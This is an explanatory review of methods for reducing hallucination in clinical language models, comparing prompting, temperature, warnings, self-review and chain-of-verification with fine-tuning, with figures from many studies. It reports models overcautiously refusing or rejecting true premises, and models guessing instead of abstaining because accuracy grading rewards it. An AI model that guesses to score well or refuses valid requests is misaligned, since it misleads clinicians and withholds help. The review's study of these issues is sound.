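# Reducing hallucination in clinical language models: training-free methods compared with fine-tuning

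## What clinical hallucinations are and the two ways to reduce them

A language model, a program that generates text, hallucinates when it makes a statement that is false or that has no support in the source it is working from. Hospitals use language models to draft notes from recorded consultations, summarise patient records and answer clinical questions, and an error in any of these can reach a patient. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which one draft note included a directive to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the physician's plan.

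A hospital or company can reduce such statements in two ways. The first is to change the model's instructions, change the documents it is given, or have a second program check its drafts, all without changing the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what it writes. The second is to train the model further, which changes the parameters or adds new ones.

### Why language models state falsehoods

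A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which a developer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. This procedure does not include checking whether a sentence is true. Drug names, doses and the words "twice daily" appear together in many documents, so a model can write a fluent prescription even when it has no basis for the dose.

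Mistakes in the training text explain part of the problem. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that pretraining would push a model towards false statements even if the text contained no mistakes at all. Their proof links writing to a simpler task, sorting. Suppose someone mixes valid statements with random plausible errors, half and half, and sorts them by the model's own probabilities: everything above a cut-off counts as valid, everything below it as an error. Then

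error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their true frequency. Both corrections are usually small. For a person's birthday, there is one valid statement and 364 erroneous ones. A model with a large δ could improve its training score by rescaling its probabilities, so pretraining tends to remove the gap. So where the model's probabilities do not separate true statements from false ones, the model will also write false ones.

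Models can learn spelling and grammar because both follow patterns, but arbitrary facts such as people's birthdays have no pattern to learn. Kalai and colleagues show that, for such facts, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, for example, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text mentions them so often. A side effect described in only one case report is more like a birthday than a capital, so models are more likely to get it wrong.

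This bound covers pretraining only. Developers then train models to follow instructions, and they could also train them to say "I don't know". Declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, is called abstention. A program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise abstained would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of the tests developers use to compare them. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average and an abstention earns none, so any answer with a chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses L points, the average becomes p − L(1 − p), and guessing scores better only when p is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a three-point penalty.

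Few tests impose such a penalty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstention. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. The 2026 version also tested four leading 2025 models on the questions, with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

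These results show clearly that models answer too often. They are weaker evidence that grading is the cause, since nobody retrained the models under different grading rules. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing this by giving models some credit during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

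### Faithfulness errors and factual errors

Much clinical writing depends on a source in the model's prompt, such as a patient record or a transcript. A faithfulness error departs from that source, while a factual error is wrong about the world. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) gives an example of each. "The patient has a history of heart failure" is a faithfulness error if the record mentions no heart failure. The claim that metformin is the first-line therapy in type 1 diabetes is a factual error for any patient, because it is the first-line therapy in type 2.

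In automated note-writing, a typical faithfulness error is a dose that nobody mentioned. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that trial staff found medications, drug allergies, blood pressures and smoking habits in their notes that had never come up in the consultation. They also noticed a drift towards particular diagnoses and their typical features. We would expect this from next-token training, since the usual details of a disease are also the most probable continuation of a note about it.

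The standard clinical example of a factual error is an outdated guideline. A clinician asks for a treatment threshold, and the model presents as current a figure that the issuing society has since replaced. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models and found outdated medical knowledge in all of them. Models generally reproduce current guidance better than old guidance, but they do not reliably link a recommendation to its date. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) asked models what guidelines had recommended in an earlier year, and their accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of their accuracy on the current versions.

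A statement can be true but unfaithful to its source. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, point out that material absent from a source is often accurate, because the model has drawn it from its training. A clinical note that adds a referral the doctor never ordered is unfaithful, even if guidelines recommend that referral. A summary can also be faithful but false, as when it repeats a misdiagnosis from the chart.

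### What counts as a hallucination in a clinical note

Researchers define hallucination in different ways. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes hallucinations as plausible but false statements, which would exclude the referral that was correct but never ordered. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewed 21 sources, only five of them empirical, and concluded that the lack of an agreed definition makes it hard to compare studies or judge whether a remedy works.

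The disagreement is sharpest over clinical notes, because writing a good one requires interpretation. Doctors turn "it hurts after I eat" into "postprandial pain" and a cluster of symptoms into a working diagnosis. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), written by employees of the clinical documentation software vendor Augnito, argues that strict checking wrongly counts this interpretation as error. In the study, a language model wrote a SOAP note (the standard format of subjective, objective, assessment and plan) for each of 100 consultation transcripts, and a language model judged the notes under two sets of rules. When the judge rejected everything that the transcript did not explicitly state, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and reasonable medical inferences, and could consult a database of medical terms, the rate for the same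 notes was 9.1%. Human reviewers found a rate of 10.4%.

Some of the strict judge's objections are hard to defend. It rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril, and "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting". It is less clear whether the lenient judge was right to accept a plan to consider a specialist referral, which the physician had never mentioned, because guidelines recommend it. The paper's sample note also gives the patient "a 15 pack-year history" of smoking. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years, and nobody asked how much. That figure looks like a hallucination under the paper's own rule that a specific dose or frequency needs an equivalent in the transcript.

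The evidence for the lenient standard is also weak. According to the acknowledgements, a single doctor checked the notes, and the judge's and doctor's averages can agree even if they object to different sentences. The paper's worked example presents two claims as true fabrications, a sulfonamide allergy and a family history of colorectal cancer, but neither appears in the printed note. A vendor also has an interest in a definition that lowers the hallucination rate.

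Doctors who use these tools do not always want them to make inferences. One in the outpatient trial complained that the software "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a cardiology clinic, mentions a draft that read "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described their cancer history. A note has to record what a particular doctor found and decided as well as be sound medicine, so an inference can be medically reasonable and still not belong in it. A competent doctor might have reached a given diagnosis, but that does not show that this one did. It seems right to accept synonyms and paraphrases, and to treat new diagnoses, quantities and orders as unsupported until the doctor confirms them.

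*RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test in which models read Indian outpatient prescriptions, takes a middle position. The model must infer each drug's active ingredient, which the prescription does not state, and the inference counts as a fabrication only when it is wrong. This works because the researchers could list the acceptable ingredients in advance, whereas a treatment plan has no such list of correct answers.

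Even when a model has to quote its evidence, the share of claims counted as supported depends on how strict the standard is. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models backed clinical claims with verbatim quotations, and most claims had at least partial support. When the quotation had to support the whole claim, the rate ranged from 33.8% to 79.0% depending on the model. A common error was turning "should" into "must". Clinicians also disagree about whether statements are supported. For *VeriFact* (2025), 25 clinicians checked 13,290 statements against patients' records, with three clinicians judging each statement. They agreed on 88.5% of single claims from text written by a language model, but on only 66.6% of sentences from text written by humans.

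The reported hallucination rate can depend as much on the unit counted as on the definition. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Asgari and colleagues, who found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences. Of those hallucinations, 44% could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If hallucinations were spread randomly across sentences, about 36% of thirty-sentence notes would contain at least one. Taylor and colleagues counted by note, and their physicians reported hallucinations in 11.5% of 356 notes. They put misattributed material, such as a spouse's anxiety medication in the patient's note, in a separate category that affected 9.3% of notes. If both categories were counted as faithfulness errors, the rate could be as high as 20.8%.

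Notes written by physicians also contain hallucinations. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), a study by the vendor Suki, blinded reviewers compared notes from Suki's software with notes that physicians wrote from the same recordings. They marked hallucinations in 31% of the software's notes and 20% of the physicians'. A hallucination rate therefore means little without its definition, its unit and a human baseline, and the safest comparisons of training-free methods with fine-tuning are those in which one team applies the same standard to both.

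### Training-free methods and further training

Both approaches start from the base model, which is the model as its developer supplies it, before a deployer adapts it. Training-free methods are those that leave the answering model's parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning updates those parameters, most commonly through supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, such as notes that clinicians have corrected. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one of them marked as better. Its usual algorithm, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one and limits how far the model drifts from a frozen copy of the starting model.

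Both kinds of training can use an adapter, a small set of added parameters. LoRA, the best-known design, freezes the original parameters and changes only the added ones. This still counts as training because the added parameters alter what the model writes.

Alansari and Luqman instead sort remedies into prompting, retrieval, reasoning and training. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) separates correcting finished outputs from changing the data or training. For a hospital, it is more useful to divide methods by whether they change the model's parameters, since a model with new parameters is in effect a new model that somebody has to test.

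Some training-free systems include trained components. A company can train a retriever, the component that searches for documents, on clinical queries, or train a checker to spot unsupported statements in the answering model's output. Both systems count as training-free because the answering model stays the same, but the company still has to collect training data and test the component it trained. Commercial products also combine training-free methods with fine-tuning. Suki's software, for example, uses both proprietary models and fine-tuned models from other companies.

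The methods differ in the errors they can reach:

| Method | How it works | Faithfulness errors | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell the model how to answer, for example from the transcript only | Can reduce them | Cannot supply a missing fact, but can invite abstention |
| Self-review | The model criticises and revises its own draft | Can catch them if the source is still in the prompt | Limited by what the model has already learned |
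| Retrieval | Software finds relevant documents at question time and places them in the prompt | Helps when the missing detail is elsewhere in the patient's record | Can supply current guidance |
| Checker | A separate program flags unsupported statements in a draft | Can compare each statement with the source | Needs an outside reference |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to reproduce example answers | Can teach it to leave gaps blank | Can add knowledge, though new facts in the training data may also raise the error rate |
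| Preference training | The model learns from pairs of better and worse answers | Can discourage additions | Can encourage abstention, but the knowledge still ages |

Faithfulness errors are easier to catch than factual errors because software can compare each statement with the patient's record. *CuraView* (2026), a system for checking discharge summaries, concentrates on them for that reason. To catch a factual error, someone must first decide which outside reference is authoritative and keep it current. Retrieval makes factual errors somewhat easier to catch, because once the current guideline is in the prompt, a checker can compare the answer with it. But as Kalai and colleagues note, when the search finds nothing useful, a model may still guess because it was trained under accuracy grading, which rewards guessing.

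### What a comparison has to establish

A deployer choosing between the two routes needs to know how many errors each one removes, and of which kind. A method that halves the number of invented doses may do nothing about outdated guidelines, and one that leaves more out of notes may replace hallucinations with omissions. The deployer also needs to compare how much computing each route requires, how much work clinicians must do to write or correct training examples, and how much longer doctors wait for a draft. Record-keeping matters too, since a retrieval system can log the document used for an answer, whereas fine-tuning leaves no comparable record linking a sentence to a training example.

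Finally, a gain may not hold at another hospital or with a different base model. Finding out requires external validation, which means testing the system on data from an institution or population not involved in building it. This is rare: *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review in which only two of thirty studies had done it.

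## Instructions and step-by-step prompting

The simplest training-free method is to change the prompt, the text a model receives before it writes. In a clinical product, the prompt usually combines the deployer's standing instructions with material for the case, such as a transcript or a doctor's question. Because each token the model writes depends on all the text before it, one added sentence can affect the whole response. But an instruction only changes how the model uses the information it already has. If a drug's dose appears in neither the training text nor the prompt, telling the model to be accurate will not supply it.

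### What a prompt can change

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested prompts for turning consultation transcripts into notes. One prompt first tells the model that it is a medical office assistant drafting documentation for a physician. It then forbids content that the transcript does not specifically mention, and tells the model to write "NOT MENTIONED" where information is missing. The ban is meant to prevent faithfulness errors. The "NOT MENTIONED" option gives the model an alternative to guessing, which it would otherwise tend to do.

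Instructions like these make additions less likely but do not prevent them. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a bedside system whose prompt contains every number the model should mention and an instruction to introduce nothing else. The designers still added a filter that rejects any text containing a number not in the prompt. The filter catches an invented blood pressure but not a misinterpretation of a real one.

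A prompt can also ask the model to reason step by step before it answers, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. The model then computes its answer from text that includes those steps. If it first writes out a patient's kidney function and a drug's dosing limits, both can influence the dose it recommends, but so can a mistake in an early step.

### Temperature

Deployers often adjust the temperature along with the prompt. This setting controls how randomly the software picks among the possible next tokens. If the model gives token i a probability pᵢ at temperature 1, then at temperature T the software picks it with probability

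pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to a wrong dose and 40% to the right one. At temperature 1, it writes the wrong dose 60% of the time. At 0.5 the figure rises to 69%, and at 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, it reaches 100%. If the right dose were the more probable one, lowering the temperature would raise accuracy by the same amounts. A low temperature therefore makes answers more repeatable, but more accurate only where the model's most probable answer is correct.

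There are still reasons to keep the temperature low. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy* notes that a high temperature increases the risk of implausible answers, although a low one may cause a model to overlook rarer diagnoses. But Asgari and colleagues ran all their experiments at temperature 0, and doctors still found 191 hallucinated sentences in the notes.

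### Warnings about false details

Some hallucinations start with a false detail in the prompt. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) created 300 simulated patient cases, which physicians validated. Each case included one invented disease, lab test, or sign seen on examination or imaging. The team wrote short and long versions with the same medical content. They tested six models under three conditions (default settings, temperature 0, and a prompt with a warning), producing 5,400 outputs. Mount Sinai's press release, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, describes the warning as a one-line reminder that the information might be inaccurate. The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

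Under default settings, the models hallucinated in 66% of cases on average. The warning reduced this to 44%, a drop of one third, although one of the senior researchers says in the press release that it cut errors "nearly in half". GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. The worst model, a distilled version of DeepSeek, exceeded 80% by default, according to Medical Economics (2025). Setting the temperature to 0 brought no significant improvement, and the short versions produced slightly more hallucinations than the long ones.

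The same group later repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). Without a warning, GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the fabricated detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o. A single mitigation prompt reduced this to 7.67%, and GPT-5 responded to the instruction much better than GPT-4o had.

These are factual errors, but a model that repeats an invented test from the case description is still faithful to its source. Instructing it to use only the given text would not prevent such errors and might even encourage them. A note-writing tool may therefore need instructions to stick to the transcript, while a tool that answers doctors' questions may need the opposite instruction, to allow for errors in the question.

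Telling a model that it may refuse can also help. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave models requests that treated the generic and brand names of one drug as two different drugs, for example by asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The models could match such names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. When the prompt said that refusing was allowed, GPT-4o refused 31. When the prompt also reminded it to recall the relevant facts, GPT-4o refused 47 and correctly explained that the two names meant the same drug.

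The much smaller Llama3-8B reacted differently to the combined prompt. Its refusals without a correct explanation of the error rose from 1 to 33 out of 50. Chen and colleagues also point out that the recall cue is hard to scale, because someone must know in advance which fact in a request will be wrong.

*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a larger test of 20 open-weight models. Reminders to verify or escalate a doubtful request reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, with improvements in 19 of the models. The test measured obedience to unsafe instructions rather than hallucination, but its findings on consistency are relevant to anyone testing a prompt. When the researchers ran the same case ten times, all ten responses fell into the same category in only 80.4% of groups, so a single good answer is weak evidence that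 a reminder works.

### Step-by-step prompting on ordinary medical questions

Results are less encouraging when the questions contain no planted falsehood. In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) compared 12 prompting techniques, ranging from a request for a direct answer to several rounds of reasoning and verification. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable comparisons afterwards. They tested seven open-weight models on five datasets, which included questions about biomedical research and long patient records, and decisions about where emergency patients should go next. They ran each combination ten times with different random seeds.

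They then made 176 comparisons of a technique with the baseline across the four main models, correcting for the number of tests. The technique was significantly better in 52 comparisons and significantly worse in 54, and the other 70 showed no significant difference. Techniques that had the model deliberate once before answering raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average, whereas repeated verification lowered it by 1.5 points. The best single technique raised it by 2.9 points.

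Chance alone would rarely produce so many significant results after correction. The techniques did change accuracy, but the direction varied, so a hospital cannot assume that a technique that helped one model on one dataset will help its own model. The evaluation is limited as evidence about hallucination because it measured accuracy, which does not distinguish an invented fact from a misread question, and included no proprietary models. Kim and colleagues (*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models*, 2025) obtained a more favourable result for chain-of-thought prompting. Eryılmaz and colleagues found more promise in using disagreement between a model's repeated answers to flag likely errors.

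### Rewriting the prompt for consultation notes

Asgari and colleagues tested prompt changes with the consultation transcript included in the prompt. In each of 18 experiments, GPT-4 wrote notes for 25 primary care consultations, for a total of 450 notes. The team used the results of each experiment to decide what to change next. Two doctors compared each sentence of the notes with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

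The hallucination rate of 1.47% cited earlier is the total for all 18 experiments. The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when nobody corrected it. They also checked the 49,590 transcript sentences for clinically relevant material missing from the notes. They counted 1,712 omissions, or 3.45%, of which 286 were major. Both rates combine good prompts with bad ones, so neither describes a system that a hospital would use. The differences between experiments are more informative:

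| Experiment | Prompt and workflow | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Instructions with a general note template | 4 major, 5 minor | 24 | 114 |
| 5 | Model extracts facts first, then writes the note from them | 25 major, 29 minor | 47 | 188 |
| 8 | Detailed SOAP template and style rules | 1 major, others minor | 10 | 74 |
| 6 | First version with output in fixed data fields | 4 in total | 61 | 130 |
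| 11 | Final version with fixed fields, style rules and set headings | 3 in total, 2 of them major | 0 | 54 |

Between experiments 3 and 8, the team replaced the general template with one that specified what belonged in each section. The new prompt allowed the model to list a problem's status as "unknown" and included instructions to report quantities and important negative findings, such as the absence of fever. The team also removed a line telling the model that every decision was "life or death". With so many changes at once, it is impossible to tell which helped.

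Major hallucinations fell by 75%, but only from four to one. If both prompts were equally good and the errors were independent, five errors would split at least this unevenly by chance more than a third of the time. The later prompts mostly helped by reducing omissions. The evidence for that is much stronger, especially in the experiments with fixed fields, where major omissions fell from 61 to none. Hallucinations barely changed in those experiments, probably because the first version of the prompt already told the model to include only what the transcript mentioned.

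In experiment 5, the team added what it calls a chain-of-thought prompt, which had the model break the transcript into short facts before writing the note. Compared with experiment 3, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions nearly doubled, likely because the model wrote the note from the extracted facts instead of the conversation. A short entry such as "chest pain" can leave out that the patient denied having it, or that the patient's father had it. The team considered the increase too large to take this version further.

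Asgari and colleagues argue that their best prompts produced fewer errors than doctors do, citing earlier research that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. Experiment 11 averaged about 0.1 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions per note. But the human figures come from a different team, whose reviewers may have counted errors and omissions differently. Asgari and colleagues also refined their prompts on the same consultations they tested them on, so the prompts could do worse on new ones.

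### Why the results conflict

The studies' results differ partly because they used different kinds of questions. Every case in the tests by Omar and colleagues contained a fabricated detail, so a model that doubted everything would have scored perfectly. A warning that makes a model more suspicious could also make it reject true information, which these tests could not detect.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested methods for catching false assumptions in questions, using both questions that contained them and ordinary questions. In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false assumptions did worse on ordinary questions because they also rejected true assumptions. In a test on assumptions from questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false assumptions but accepted only 33% of the true ones.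 With reasoning switched on, it rejected 98% of the false ones and accepted 22% of the true ones.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common false assumptions are. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real questions to a chatbot and found false assumptions in about 13%. They therefore calculated overall performance as

0.13 × (score on questions with false assumptions) + 0.87 × (score on ordinary questions)

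With these weights, a method must gain about 6.7 points on questions with false assumptions to offset each point it loses on ordinary ones. Simply asking the model to answer the question gave the best overall score.

The share may be higher among patients, who often lack the knowledge to spot a mistaken assumption. *MedRedFlag* (2026) collects 1,103 patient questions in which a physician had to redirect the patient, and identifies 1,875 false assumptions in them. This shows that false assumptions arise without anyone planting them. But every question in the collection contains at least one, so it can't be used to estimate how often patients make them.

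The same arithmetic applies to the GPT-5 result. The mitigation prompt prevented an error in about 57 of every 100 cases with a fabricated detail. If 13% of real cases contained a false detail and all errors mattered equally, the prompt would be worth using as long as it caused errors in fewer than about 9 in 100 ordinary cases. If only 1% did, the limit would be about 6 in 1,000. A hospital would have to test the prompt on ordinary cases to find out whether it stays below the limit.

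The effect of an instruction also depends on the model. GPT-4o and GPT-5 responded strongly to a good instruction, whereas Llama3-8B mostly responded by refusing to answer, and the mixed results from Eryılmaz and colleagues come entirely from open-weight models. The trade-off also appears in stronger models, as the Gemini results show, and these models may respond more strongly to an instruction that has unwanted effects.

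In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu (2026) gave 47 models medical exam questions with an added sentence asking them to consider equity. The share of responses that introduced a patient characteristic absent from the question, such as race or socioeconomic status, rose from 0.7% to 33.1%, and it rose in every model. The rate averaged 49% in leading proprietary models and 19% in models fine-tuned for medicine. A neutral instruction of similar length had far less effect.

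Most of these additions were general statements about populations, and many were accurate. But in 2.4% of responses the added material changed the answer, nearly always to a wrong one. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis, but when the equity sentence was added, it considered disease rates in Black and Hispanic women, although the question did not give the patient's race, and switched to Hashimoto's thyroiditis. Mardian and Liu suggest other instructions could have similar effects; for example, a request to consider costs might lead a model to bring up insurance.

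Finally, a large improvement may mostly reflect a weak starting prompt. The fall from 61 major omissions to none looks dramatic partly because experiment 6 did so poorly; experiment 3, which used an ordinary template, had 24. Omar and colleagues likewise compared their warning with default settings, so a product whose instructions already tell the model to question doubtful information would probably gain less from it. A hospital considering a new instruction should compare it with its current prompt and count omissions as well as hallucinations.

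## Self-review and disagreement between repeated answers

Besides giving a model instructions before it answers, a deployer can run it again afterwards. One option is self-review, in which the model checks its answer and tries to correct any errors. Another is to ask the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning that they may be wrong. This second method can't correct an answer, but it lets the system abstain.

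### The self-review loop

The model drafts an answer, then receives a second prompt containing the question, the draft and an instruction to look for errors. If it reports any, it writes a revised answer, which goes through the same critique. The loop stops when the model reports no errors or after a fixed number of rounds.

*Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early medical version of self-review. The model first writes background knowledge about the question, and a scorer rates how factual that text is. If the score is too low, the model receives it in the next prompt and rewrites the text. Once the background passes, the model uses it to answer the question, and a second scorer checks that the answer is consistent with the background. A last check compares the answer with the question, and the whole process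 restarts if they don't match.

The team tested the loop on questions drawn from biomedical papers, and crowd workers checked the answers sentence by sentence. The share of sentences that contradicted the references or that the workers could not verify fell from 8.06% to 6.33% for ChatGPT and from 8.69% to 7.38% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model. About four fifths of such sentences remained. Specific criticism worked better than a general request to "refine" the text. On a scale from −1 to 1 for agreement with the reference answer, ChatGPT scored 0.68 with the full loop, 0.55 with the general request, and 0.59 when it answered directly.

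The main weakness is the factuality scorer, which sums the log-probabilities a language model assigns to each token of the background text. This sum measures how plausible the text is, so a common misconception can score well. Ji and colleagues present their method as a complement to retrieval and do not consider it ready for direct use in practice.

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, found ten studies that used self-reflection or verification. In the more recent *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) got less encouraging results when they had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini review their answers up to ten times. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point on US licensing exam questions. On Spanish specialist exams, it fell by 0.8 points for GPT-4o and did not change for GPT-4o-mini. On PubMedQA, a set of questions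 about research abstracts, it fell by about two points for both models. Accuracy did not improve steadily with more rounds of review.

When GPT-4o reviewed its own first answers, it accepted more than 85% of them without revision on every dataset. On PubMedQA, 29% of its first answers were wrong, so even if every answer it flagged for revision was wrong, it must have accepted about half of its errors.

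### Chain-of-verification

A model that reviews a draft has the draft in its prompt, so a false statement there makes the same statement more likely in the review. Chain-of-verification reduces this effect by hiding the draft while the model checks individual facts. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps:

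1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It compares the new answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

In the paper's example, a list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. The model answers "Chicago" when asked separately where she was born, and the final list omits her. A clinical version could turn "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" into a question about the usual dose of apixaban.

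Self-review can work because models often answer a short question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a longer text. Llama 65B, an open model without instruction training, got only about 17% of names right when it listed people by profession and birthplace, but about 70% of its answers were right when it was asked about each person separately.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also measured the effect of hiding the draft, using short biographies and an automatic fact-checker. The checker rated 55.9% of the facts in ordinary drafts as supported. This rose to 60.8% when the model wrote and answered its check questions in a single prompt, with the draft in view, and to 63.7% when it answered each question in a separate prompt without the draft. Adding a step in which the model compared each answer with the draft raised the figure to 71.4%.

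The revised biographies were shorter, averaging 12.3 facts instead of 16.6. Based on these averages, unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. The lists of people lost a larger share of their correct answers. The best version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, but it also cut correct names by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. A loss that large would be a serious problem in a medication list.

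Open check questions ("Where was she born?") also gave better results than yes/no questions. In some examples, the model tended to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question contained. None of these tests were medical. The model had no outside documents, and a system with web search still did better on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that in specialised fields, chain-of-verification without external data may confirm wrong answers.

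### Why models miss their own errors

A model may miss an error in its own draft because it still lacks the knowledge that would have prevented it. But models also miss errors that they could detect. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check it. They then presented exactly the same claim as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory.

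Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the false arithmetic in its own reasoning, but flagged it in 87% of cases when it appeared as a memory entry. GPT-4o's flagging rate rose from 40% to 90% when the claim came from the user. The difference was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, although each had only 30 problems. Part of the effect came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the false step, so moving the claim mainly made errors visible and did little for accuracy.

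*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) links this blind spot to training. In several common sets of example conversations, the typical answer contains no word that signals a correction. Adding "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. These experiments mostly used arithmetic and logic problems, which a model can solve again, but it can't work out a guideline it never learned.

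It is less clear whether stronger models are better at correcting themselves. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors on maths problems, while the more accurate DeepSeek corrected only 16.7%. Li suggests that the errors a strong model still makes are "deeper" and harder to fix. But DeepSeek made only about 30 errors in 500 problems and corrected about five of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

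Outside evidence gives the model something to check its draft against. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) notes that some reported successes of self-review depended on feedback based on the correct answers, which a hospital would not have. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) is more favourable, reporting gains with and without external resources, though the gains were more stable with them. In note-writing, the model can already check its draft against the consultation transcript, so self-review should work better on faithfulness errors than on factual errors.

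### Med-HEAL: reviewing answers about discharge notes

In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) tested self-review with the patient's record in the prompt. They used EHRNoteQA, which has 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries. To collect realistic errors, they first had BioMistral-7B, an open model with extra training on biomedical papers, answer every question. GPT-4o compared the answers with the reference answers and marked 348 as wrong. Three medical students checked a sample of 100, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority verdict on 94.

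Each entry in the resulting error set contains the discharge summary, the question, the wrong answer, the correct answer and a description of the main error. The set includes errors other than invented facts. GPT-4o found incomplete reasoning in 82% of the wrong answers and fabricated sources in only 5%, and the paper's list of error types includes omitted medications. BioMistral answered 74% of questions correctly with one discharge note but only 39% with three.

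The team tested five open models, including BioMistral, in two main ways. In the self-critique arm, the model answers the question and then looks for the most significant error in its answer. If it finds none, the answer stands. Otherwise, software finds the case in the error set with the most similar discharge summary. The model writes a new answer using its own description of the error and an example of a good answer from that case. It checks the new answer and keeps the original if the revision seems worse. The process takes about three times as long as answering directly.

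In the retrieval arm, the prompt includes a wrong answer from a similar case and its correction, and there is no critique. The table gives accuracy as GPT-4o judged it, and the gains the paper reports after correcting for GPT-4o's judging errors.

| Model | Direct answer | Past error as example | Self-critique | Reported gain from self-critique, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 53.8% | 49.7% | 50.8% | 2.3 points |
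| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9% | 75.9% | 81.9% | 9.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1% | 89.0% | 90.1% | 2.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 86.9% | 92.6% | 1.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 1.7 points |

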